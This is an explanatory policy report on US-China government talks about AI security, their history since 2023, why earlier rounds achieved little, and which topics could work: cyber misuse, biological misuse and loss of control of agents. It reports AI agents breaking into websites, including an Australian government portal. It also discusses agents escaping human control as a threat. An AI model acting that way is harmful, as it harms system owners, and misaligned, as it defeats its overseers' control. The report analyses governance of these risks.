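# Security talks between the United States and China on artificial intelligence, and the role of democratic allies

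## What the talks are and how they came about

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since November 2023 their governments have held a few widely spaced talks about the dangers of these systems, most of which produced little more than a sentence or two that both leaders could accept. The most ambitious arrangement so far dates from September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI and a line for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In early December The Korea Times, in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), reported that a fourth meeting within the year, a record, was days away.

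### What AI security covers

AI security means protecting states and people from serious harm by AI systems. Such harm can come from misuse, such as using a system to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, from accidental failures, or from armed forces leaving decisions to AI that a commander should make. It can also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

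Officials no longer treat that last case as hypothetical. As leaders gathered in Shenzhen, Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online on their own) built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories had reported similar incidents. Much of the worry concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time, and what could happen if non-state actors such as criminal or terrorist groups obtained their abilities. According to Yeni Şafak, in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the dialogue cover both problems, with protocols for dealing with uncontrollable agents and with the spread of cyber and biological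 weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

The dispute over chips runs alongside the talks but is a separate issue. It is about who gets to build powerful AI systems, while AI security is about what those systems may do to people once built. Washington uses export controls, legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-backed newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. China can also put pressure on the United States through the minerals used in chips and military equipment.

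In practice, the AI dialogue and the trade talks are hard to keep apart because the same people handle both. According to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried by Global Times in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the AI dialogue falls under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent. This creates a constant temptation to use linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. For example, a delegation angry about a new chip rule could refuse to set a date for the next AI session.

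AI security also differs from general AI regulation, the laws a government applies to companies and users on its own territory in areas such as privacy, copyright or consumer protection. Two governments can promise to warn each other of a runaway system without passing any such law. The distinction matters in Washington because the president is hostile to regulation but has agreed to the talks.

### Who talks to whom

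Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track I, serving government officials speak for their states. In unofficial talks, or Track II, experts and former officials can explore ideas freely because they cannot commit their governments to them. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a series of Track II talks on AI since 2019. Unofficial talks that serving officials join in a private capacity are called Track 1.5.

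The dialogue of September 2026 is official, as are the regular contacts between the two armed forces, which predate it and have grown in recent months. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and The Korea Times reported another session in Shanghai, from 18 to 20 November, on unsafe encounters between the two militaries. Such contacts often produce confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as advance notice or a hotline, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's forces.

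The planned AI incident channel is a similar arrangement. It would be an agreed line for one government to tell the other about a serious AI incident. To work, it needs a notification threshold, an agreed level of harm or danger above which a government must report. The leaders did not name one when they announced the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

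Outsiders learn about official talks mainly from readouts, each government's published summaries of a meeting. These can differ even where the substance is the same. The White House's September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Asked about the discrepancy, the Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the American term, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference over a name is harmless, but a similar difference over which decisions an army may leave to a machine would be more serious.

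### The meetings so far

- In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside in California, agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.
- In May 2024 officials from both sides met in Geneva for a single day. No second round followed before Biden left office.
- In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
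- In May 2026 Trump and Xi held a summit in Beijing and agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) recalled in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- From 20 to 23 September 2026 the two trade teams met in New York and Washington and, by the Chinese commerce ministry's account, held a first session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi then announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit.
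- On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI; the Chinese account had Xi asking, more broadly, that AI always remain under human control.

Eighteen months passed between the Lima and Beijing meetings, and the United States changed presidents in that time. The talks have moved faster since May 2026 than ever before, though much of that pace depends on two leaders who happen to be meeting often.

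### What each government says it wants

Trump describes AI mainly as a race that the United States has to win. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in mid-September, after the heads of several American laboratories called for slower development, he phoned Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia to say that the country must beat China, and that he dismissed the fear of AI taking over as a "hoax". Before the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to Khaleej Times in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen he told leaders that his government opposed any form of "globalist regulation", but acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that required great care.

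One day after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters at the White House that the two of them would make "joint guardrails" for AI. The American public radio station KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

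The statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules written by an international body and sees a bargain between two governments as different. Bessent's comments suggest this. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports his view that the understanding on military AI is separate from the competition, and that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On this reading, the United States will discuss particular dangers with China while trying to stay ahead of it in everything. But Trump has not set out the position himself, and until he does, his negotiators have considerable latitude but little mandate.

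Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen. In the summer he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to put it into practice. In July he gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in writing the rules. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, and Xinhua used the line in the headline of *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). That principle is in some tension with a dialogue reserved for the two largest AI powers. Another spokesman, Guo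 Jiakun, addressed this by calling the talks with Washington an "important pathway" to governance for everyone.

Beijing has been much cooler towards proposals to slow AI down. On 14 September reporters asked Guo about the appeal by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had endorsed. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He may have been responding to Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security at least as much as to the risks of the technology, since the reporters' question covered that claim too, as Global Times reported in *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. China's cyberspace regulator has issued an updated safety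 framework which, according to Mint, warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and of progress that outruns people's ability to keep control. Chinese officials seem to take a fair number of the risks seriously, but they distrust an American company proposing the remedy.

Neither government intends to slow down, and neither has offered the other a limit on what its laboratories may build. Their stated positions overlap on two narrower points. Both endorse human control, at least as a phrase, and both say they are willing to pass on warnings.

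### How large the gap is

American officials say that China is well behind, but their evidence is mostly about chips. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and that Chinese orders for it were scarce because the country was trying to build its own supply, an effort in which it was "probably many years behind". He gave no measurement, and he was defending his government's export policy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, figures that The Straits Times cited in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The November rules aim to stop the renting, so the forecast may already be out of date,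 and any estimate of smuggling is rough. More important, a capable model depends on more than computing power. A developer with fewer chips can partly catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. China can therefore be years behind in making chips but much closer in the models themselves. The models are what matter for security, and Bessent's own complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks implies that a model need not be the best in the world to help somebody break into a hospital's network.

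### Where the allies come in

The democratic allies are democracies with a defence treaty or a close security partnership with the United States, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and most members of the European Union. They have no seat in the dialogue, though much of what it deals with is on their territory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and materials, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need, so American export controls are much less effective if these governments do not apply similar ones. Taiwan, which manufactures most of the advanced chips, is a special case because it relies on American support without a defence treaty and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory.

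Allies also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Japan, South Korea and Canada have set up their own institutes. Through this work, allies gain technical knowledge that American negotiators could use, and rely somewhat less on what AI companies claim.

AI incidents also affect allies. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, yet nothing in the September announcement would oblige the United States or China, which are now designing an incident channel, to warn Canberra of the next case. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the gathering in Shenzhen that the absence of global governance for AI was an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. A day later, Trump rejected the idea in front of the same audience. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, maintains that Washington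 does not force countries in the region into an "existential choice" between itself and Beijing, but that leaves open how much say those countries have in agreements between the two.

Three questions remain. Why have three years of talks between the two countries with the most at stake produced so little? What could each gain from the other that is worth the risk of talking? And what role should there be for allies who bear some of the danger and have some of the means to reduce it, but do not take part in the talks?

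## Finding out why earlier talks produced little

Before 2026 the two governments had held formal talks on AI only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and much of what negotiators now believe about the other side comes from that meeting. The evidence is lopsided because several American participants have described the meeting to journalists, while accounts of the Chinese side come mostly from the foreign ministry's readout and outside analysts.

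### One day in Geneva

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi did not agree to hold the first formal round until April 2024, five months after the Woodside summit, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). That left a few weeks to prepare. The agenda was wide, and a senior American official who expected to discuss "the full range of risks" declined to name specifics. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reported that the officials also planned to discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", so they had apparently not settled what the meeting was about. Analysts in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, published a few months earlier, doubted that the two governments agreed on which problem they were trying to solve.

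The White House (2024) and the Chinese foreign ministry each published a readout. The website Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
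| Others present | Department of Commerce | Science ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator, industry ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI must be beneficial, safe and fair, and the United Nations should lead on global rules |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
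| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two leaders agreed at Woodside |

Both governments called the talks "constructive", and neither disclosed that the Americans thought they had gone badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that a large US delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account in a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but said they "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and sought geopolitical advantage.

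China's aims were fairly clear. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that its delegation tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits and proposed joint research projects. But US officials had already ruled out both. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that on a press call four days before the meeting, they said technology protection was "not up for negotiation" and that they would not collaborate on frontier research. The United States, in turn, raised a worry that Chinese officials considered theoretical.

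On the same call the Americans had said that they sought no particular deliverables, only an exchange of views. By that standard the meeting did roughly what it was meant to do, yet the four attendees remember having high hopes for it. The disappointment suggests that parts of the US delegation had private aims that their government had not adopted, or at least not announced.

Chinese accounts are milder. In the state-run China Daily, *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) quoted experts who welcomed a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. The most useful Chinese account, by an analyst writing for Geopolitechs, is franker than either. He called the meeting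 a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", though he thought it a success that the two sides had sat down calmly at all. He also noted that the foreign ministry had put its North America department in charge of the Chinese team, even though its arms control department negotiates global rules on AI. He concluded that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as a matter of US-China relations, with AI safety second, while Washington saw it as a professional exchange about risk.

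### Why no second meeting followed

Neither government abandoned the talks in May 2024. In June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said that Washington wanted to continue, and the Geopolitechs analyst expected another round. The two governments also agreed that year on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, announced in Lima in November. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* reports that it took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with Moscow to agree to it.

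The lack of progress after the US election is easy to explain. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Center's post at the State Department also ended with the change of government.

The lack of a second round in the summer and autumn of 2024 is harder to explain, because Biden was still in office and both sides said they were interested. In July China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not formally cover AI, and the Lima statement followed four months later, but the suspension cannot have made a second round easier to arrange. The approaching American election also gave Beijing a reason to wait and see whom it would be dealing with.

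### Distrust

Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That suspicion alone did not decide the outcome of the talks, which expanded even as it grew. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, described how relations over AI had worsened by early September. Americans accused Chinese firms of distilling their models, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese vulnerability database reported a back door in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. About three weeks after Xiao wrote this, Trump and Xi kept the dialogue they had agreed on in May and added incident notification to its agenda.

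R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said that those talks had relied for seven years on mutual interest, without mutual trust, and compared them with American contacts with Moscow during the Cold War. Two governments that suspect each other may still both want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen.

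Distrust better explains why the leaders promised so little. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that they agreed only to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, and that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke of "no specific new AI developments". A suspicious government gives up almost nothing by discussing a channel that has no notification threshold. The September agreement shows that the two governments can reach an agreement despite distrust, but distrust may still matter.

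Fear of revealing capabilities is a narrower form of the same problem. Former US officials quoted by Chow recommend the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives China a good reason to say little in them. The United States is guarded too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models against a benchmark. The benchmark is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal how the country attacks and defends networks. When Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, many in Washington take this as a request for American technology.

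If this fear were a main cause, the two governments would agree only on things that require no disclosure. Their agreements so far fit that pattern, since neither side had to reveal secrets to promise human control, hold a series of meetings or set up a channel without a notification threshold. But officials short of time would have chosen the same easy subjects, so the pattern does not prove much. Negotiating a notification threshold would be a better test, because both sides would have to discuss which abilities they consider dangerous and how they would detect them.

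### Chip controls

American participants recall that China tied AI safety to export controls at the Geneva talks. If Beijing had held strictly to that link, it would have refused any agreement in 2026 until Washington eased the controls.

US chip export controls did not stop Beijing from agreeing to talks. Xi agreed to the dialogue in May while the controls were in force. On 19 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not shipping. Six days later, Beijing still agreed to continue the dialogue.

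These are imperfect tests. By Bessent's account, Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they were allowed to buy, so Beijing may have wanted them less than it did in 2024. The same officials were bargaining over trade in September, and China may have received some other concession in return. The evidence does show that China will talk about AI security while it objects to chip controls. Nobody has asked it to make a major concession under those conditions, so it is unknown whether it would.

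### Delegations and preparation

Another common explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

The two readouts support only part of this. China's delegation included its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, a broader technical range than the American list shows, though a ministry's name doesn't show whether it sent an engineer or a generalist. The American team does not look especially technical either. Chhabra and Center made technology policy, and neither government mentioned the AI Safety Institute, the part of the Commerce Department that tested models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic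 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from June 2026, says the Geneva talks sorely lacked technical expertise and that generalists from diplomatic and National Security Council channels ran them. The accounts also disagree about what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a meeting about military uses of AI, but neither readout mentions the armed forces and neither list includes a defence ministry. The evidence for a mismatch is strongest for the leaders, since a specialist in relations with America sat opposite two specialists in technology and security.

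Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In the podcast with Edelman he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", with each side expecting a different agenda and a different result. He had left government long before 2024, so this is the judgement of a well-informed outsider, but the facts support it, as does the contrast with Lima. The nuclear statement was a single sentence that both sides could examine word by word, and it took more than a year to negotiate, whereas the Geneva meeting had a few weeks of preparation and no text.

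On this view, a better-prepared round should produce more, and the 2026 round did produce modestly more. When Trump and Xi announced the new dialogue in May, they knew they would meet again in September, which gave their officials a deadline. The two teams then met for several days before the leaders did. But Xiao noted in early September that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims, which left American proposals to fill the gap. The September announcement contained more than anything from Geneva, but there are only two cases to compare and much else changed between them, so better preparation can explain only part of the improvement.

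The leaders of the two teams are no longer mismatched. Bessent and He Lifeng both handle finance and trade, and neither is a specialist in AI, an arrangement few experts would have recommended.

### Skill in one place, authority in another

Asia Society argues that even well-matched delegations will struggle because of an "expertise-authority gap". To negotiate about frontier models and keep its commitments, a government needs people who can test a model, others who can judge the threat to national security, and others who understand the consequences for industry, as well as diplomats and someone with access to the leader. Neither country has brought all these people together in one institution.

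The largest group of US government experts on testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and its agreements with the laboratories are voluntary. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its test results. The Treasury leads the talks and has influence with the president, but it has few staff working on AI and little experience with it.

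The problem takes a different form in China, where the foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the internet regulator, the planning commission or the army. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not and has no government authority. Unofficial talks have not made up for the lack of technical expertise. Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants came from foreign policy and the military, and few from science or industry.

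Before the September summit, Asia Society made a prediction that follows from this argument, that backing from the leaders would produce "a channel, not a process". The result fits that prediction fairly well. The two governments plan an incident channel, but they have given no public sign of agreeing on who would judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Lima statement also fits, since affirming that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons requires no one to test anything.

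Asia Society overstates its case when it says that the Geneva channel ended primarily because the wrong institutions staffed it. Sullivan offered his successors the dialogue, and they did not want it. They would probably have turned it down even if model testers had staffed it. The staffing problem explains why talks that do take place remain shallow, but it does less to explain why they stop.

### Elections and suspended talks

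Turnover in Washington explains why the talks stopped during the eighteen months between Lima and the Beijing summit. A week after Geneva, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The Trump administration did let them lapse. It returned to the idea in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. That alarm brought the talks back, and the new team started largely from scratch. Turnover cannot explain why Geneva went badly or why nothing followed in the next six months.

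China often suspends channels of communication when relations sour, as it did with military maritime talks in 2022 and nuclear arms control talks in 2024. In 2026, however, the leaders kept meeting despite quarrels over sanctions, robots and chips. One possible reason is that Xi now has a personal stake in the talks, since he announced them with Trump. Another is that the 2026 disputes were about technology and trade, while the suspensions of 2022 and 2024 were both about Taiwan. If the second explanation is right, the AI dialogue has not yet faced the kind of crisis that usually ends such talks.

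### Whether either side means it

Some former US officials think China's concern about AI safety is for show. Center expects Beijing to want little from the talks beyond a competitive advantage. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) and unaware of its dangers. They can also point out that China has declined to join the American-drafted political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments support. In earlier negotiations, such as those on joining the World Trade Organization, China presented itself as lagging behind and won easier terms.

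There is also considerable evidence, most of it from after the Geneva talks, that China takes these risks seriously. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023 (The Diplomat, 2024), but signing a declaration is weak evidence. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued a risk framework that covers loss of control and the use of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in Beijing that year, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own rules for managing frontier risks. The heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss safety testing in public. Center himself now says that a body of Chinese researchers takes the risks more seriously and that the leadership speaks about them a little more openly.

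Sullivan also explains the 2024 talks without assuming that the Chinese delegation was insincere. He thinks Chinese officials were much less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was near, and so found talk of runaway systems abstract. A delegation that held this view would have behaved in Geneva much as China's did. The charge of insincerity was plausible on the evidence of 2024 and has become weaker since. But nearly all the newer evidence is documents and speeches, and China has not yet accepted a limit that would significantly hold back its own frontier developers for the sake of a shared danger.

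The Chinese, in turn, suspect that Washington uses safety to hold China back. American writing partly supports this suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest" ones on American capabilities. McGuire also favours tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead. Center closed his advice to the new negotiators by saying that the United States must lead in every part of AI. The American president also calls the fear of AI taking over a hoax, so a Chinese official may fairly wonder how seriously to take his government's warnings.

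Yet Washington hardly needed safety as a pretext, since it had been restricting chips openly, on military grounds, well before Geneva. Its safety measures have also burdened American companies. The Biden administration planned to explain its required safety tests to the Chinese in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, partly because it feared that attackers would get round their safeguards. The ban covered allies as well as China, and Anthropic took Fable off the market until the government relented. A government interested only in containing Beijing would be unlikely to act this way, although the episode also showed how quickly a safety concern in Washington becomes a restriction on foreigners.

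An essay in Project Syndicate is more critical of both governments, arguing that they voice support for dialogue without real commitment because each wants the rest of the world to see it talking. This probably describes much of what happened in Geneva. Negotiators don't have to settle the two governments' motives, however. Center recommends having a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask the same of the United States.

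### What preparation can and cannot fix

A negotiator can largely remove two of the causes before a round begins:

- Clashing expectations. The sides can exchange a written agenda and a list of what each will refuse to discuss. The clash over chips and joint research in Geneva was visible four days ahead to anyone who read the American press briefing.
- Mismatched leaders. Each side can find out which department will lead the other's delegation, and what that choice implies, in time to adjust its own.

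Preparation can reduce two others:

- Fear of revealing capabilities. Early rounds can keep to subjects on which neither side has to show what its models can do, although a notification threshold will eventually test that limit.
- Linkage to chip controls. Negotiators can agree that a new trade measure will not cancel a session already scheduled, but they cannot bind the officials who issue such measures.

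The remaining causes are beyond a negotiator's reach:

- General distrust between the two governments.
- The lack of a body that joins technical skill to authority, which only the leaders can create, and which Asia Society expects to take years.
- American elections.
- A crisis over Taiwan, after which Beijing may suspend the talks however well they are going.

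## Choosing what to discuss and what to leave out

In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss runaway systems and the Chinese wanted to discuss chips, and neither side got the discussion it wanted. The new dialogue could also disappoint both sides, since much of its agenda is still open. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, lists a wider range of topics proposed by Chinese experts, from terrorist misuse to deepfakes, fraud and employment.

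Four questions help to cut such a list down.

- Are both countries exposed to the harm? If only one is, the other will want payment for its help.
- Does the harm come from an accident or a third party? If it comes from the rival's gain, whatever one side concedes the other side wins, and the talks become a contest over strength.
- Can officials discuss the subject without handing over secret or dangerous knowledge? Some facts about how a model could help make a pathogen would be harmful in anybody's hands.
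- Can each government act on it at home, through laws, agencies or companies that it can direct?

Few subjects meet all of these conditions, and one can meet them because it is too trivial for anyone to object to. Still, Chinese scholars set similar conditions. In the newsletter's summary, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow issues where the two countries clearly share the risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity and a limited scope, and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States defines alone.

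### What the two sides have put in writing

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic search for common ground in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 44 government and company documents (30 Chinese and 14 American), read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy they covered. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells its own public. Two of the researchers then independently rated the countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

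Agreement was strong on only two risks: systems whose workings users cannot see and systems that work unreliably. It was moderate on the testing of models and on dangerous capabilities, which include help with weapons, cyber attacks and escape from human control. It was weak on risk assessments and on disclosing information.

The sample is dated because much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The Chinese set included 13 company documents, while the American set included only three. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently they had sorted the passages.

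A larger difficulty is that the two governments can use the same terms without having a shared interest. Both want reliable AI, for example, but each can pursue it without the other's help. A government may also care about a risk that is rarely discussed in its country. The researchers found little Chinese discussion of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The comparison is most useful to negotiators for showing which terms the other side will recognise and which terms mean different things to each side, but it cannot show which promises either government would keep.

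### Cyber attacks by non-state actors

Washington has been most definite about misuse by non-state actors. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Xi called in July for preventing "malicious use", according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the talks in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September. A Chinese standard for generative AI also lists writing malware as a possible misuse.

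Hospitals, banks and power companies in both countries depend on much of the same open-source software, so both countries are exposed to its flaws. When an AI system finds a flaw in a widely used program, one government could pass the repair to the other as soon as it exists. They could also describe how criminals got round a model's safeguards, once the developer has closed the gap. They should not exchange details of unrepaired flaws, attack tools or the classified thresholds that Washington uses to judge cyber ability.

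Critics can object that the term "non-state" is convenient for two governments that hack each other. In 2015 both promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking or knowingly support such theft. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". A new promise about criminals would face the same problem if the two governments disagreed over who was behind an attack. Repairing software flaws largely avoids this problem because it protects against both gangs and intelligence services. But it also means losing flaws that both countries' intelligence services hope to use, so they will be reluctant to give them up.

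Acting at home is difficult because Chinese firms release many of their models with open weights. Anyone can download and run these models, and no government can recall a downloaded copy. Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. Beijing may see that as an attack on a commercial strategy that has served it well. Cai has already warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter.

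### Biological and chemical misuse

Neither government gains if a terrorist releases a pathogen, and an epidemic would spread across borders. Bessent has included biological weapons in the protocols he wants. Siddiqui and colleagues found that China's cybersecurity standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but dropped the reference from a later draft. The committee's September 2025 framework covers the danger again.

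The United States and China do not yet mean the same thing by testing AI models for biological risk. CAICT, a Chinese think tank linked to the industry ministry, checked models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order was concerned with how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already find on the internet. A model could avoid every forbidden phrase and still help somebody through the practical steps at which amateurs usually fail. If the two governments agreed to "test for biological risk" without agreeing on what to measure, each could report success on a different test.

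The United States and China could safely compare how developers sort requests by danger, when a model should refuse, and how to decide which scientists get access to a less restricted version. They must not exchange the test questions, the answers, or a record of where a particular model gave real help, because an attacker could use it as a guide. They also must not share information about gaps in either country's defences against particular diseases.

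In much of this subject, anything safe to exchange will be too general to be useful. But the United States and China could agree on what a test should measure without sharing hazardous details, and doing so would remove the largest misunderstanding that the documents reveal.

### Loss of control of AI agents

Chinese officials treated the danger of losing control of AI as academic in 2024, but Xi now regularly calls for human control of AI. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of checking the brakes before setting off, and CICIR, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological or financial trouble. In the United States, Bessent has proposed a protocol for uncontrollable agents. Even Trump, who dismisses the fear of an AI takeover, told the APEC leaders that "we have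 to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

An agent's escape is almost by definition an accident, and because agents work over the internet, the victim can be in any country, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. After such an event, the responsible government could explain what the agent did, how its operators noticed and how they stopped it. Xiao also proposes joint or parallel exercises for officials to rehearse an AI emergency. Neither side should reveal a model's weights, the layout of a laboratory's defences or any unrepaired flaw that the agent used.

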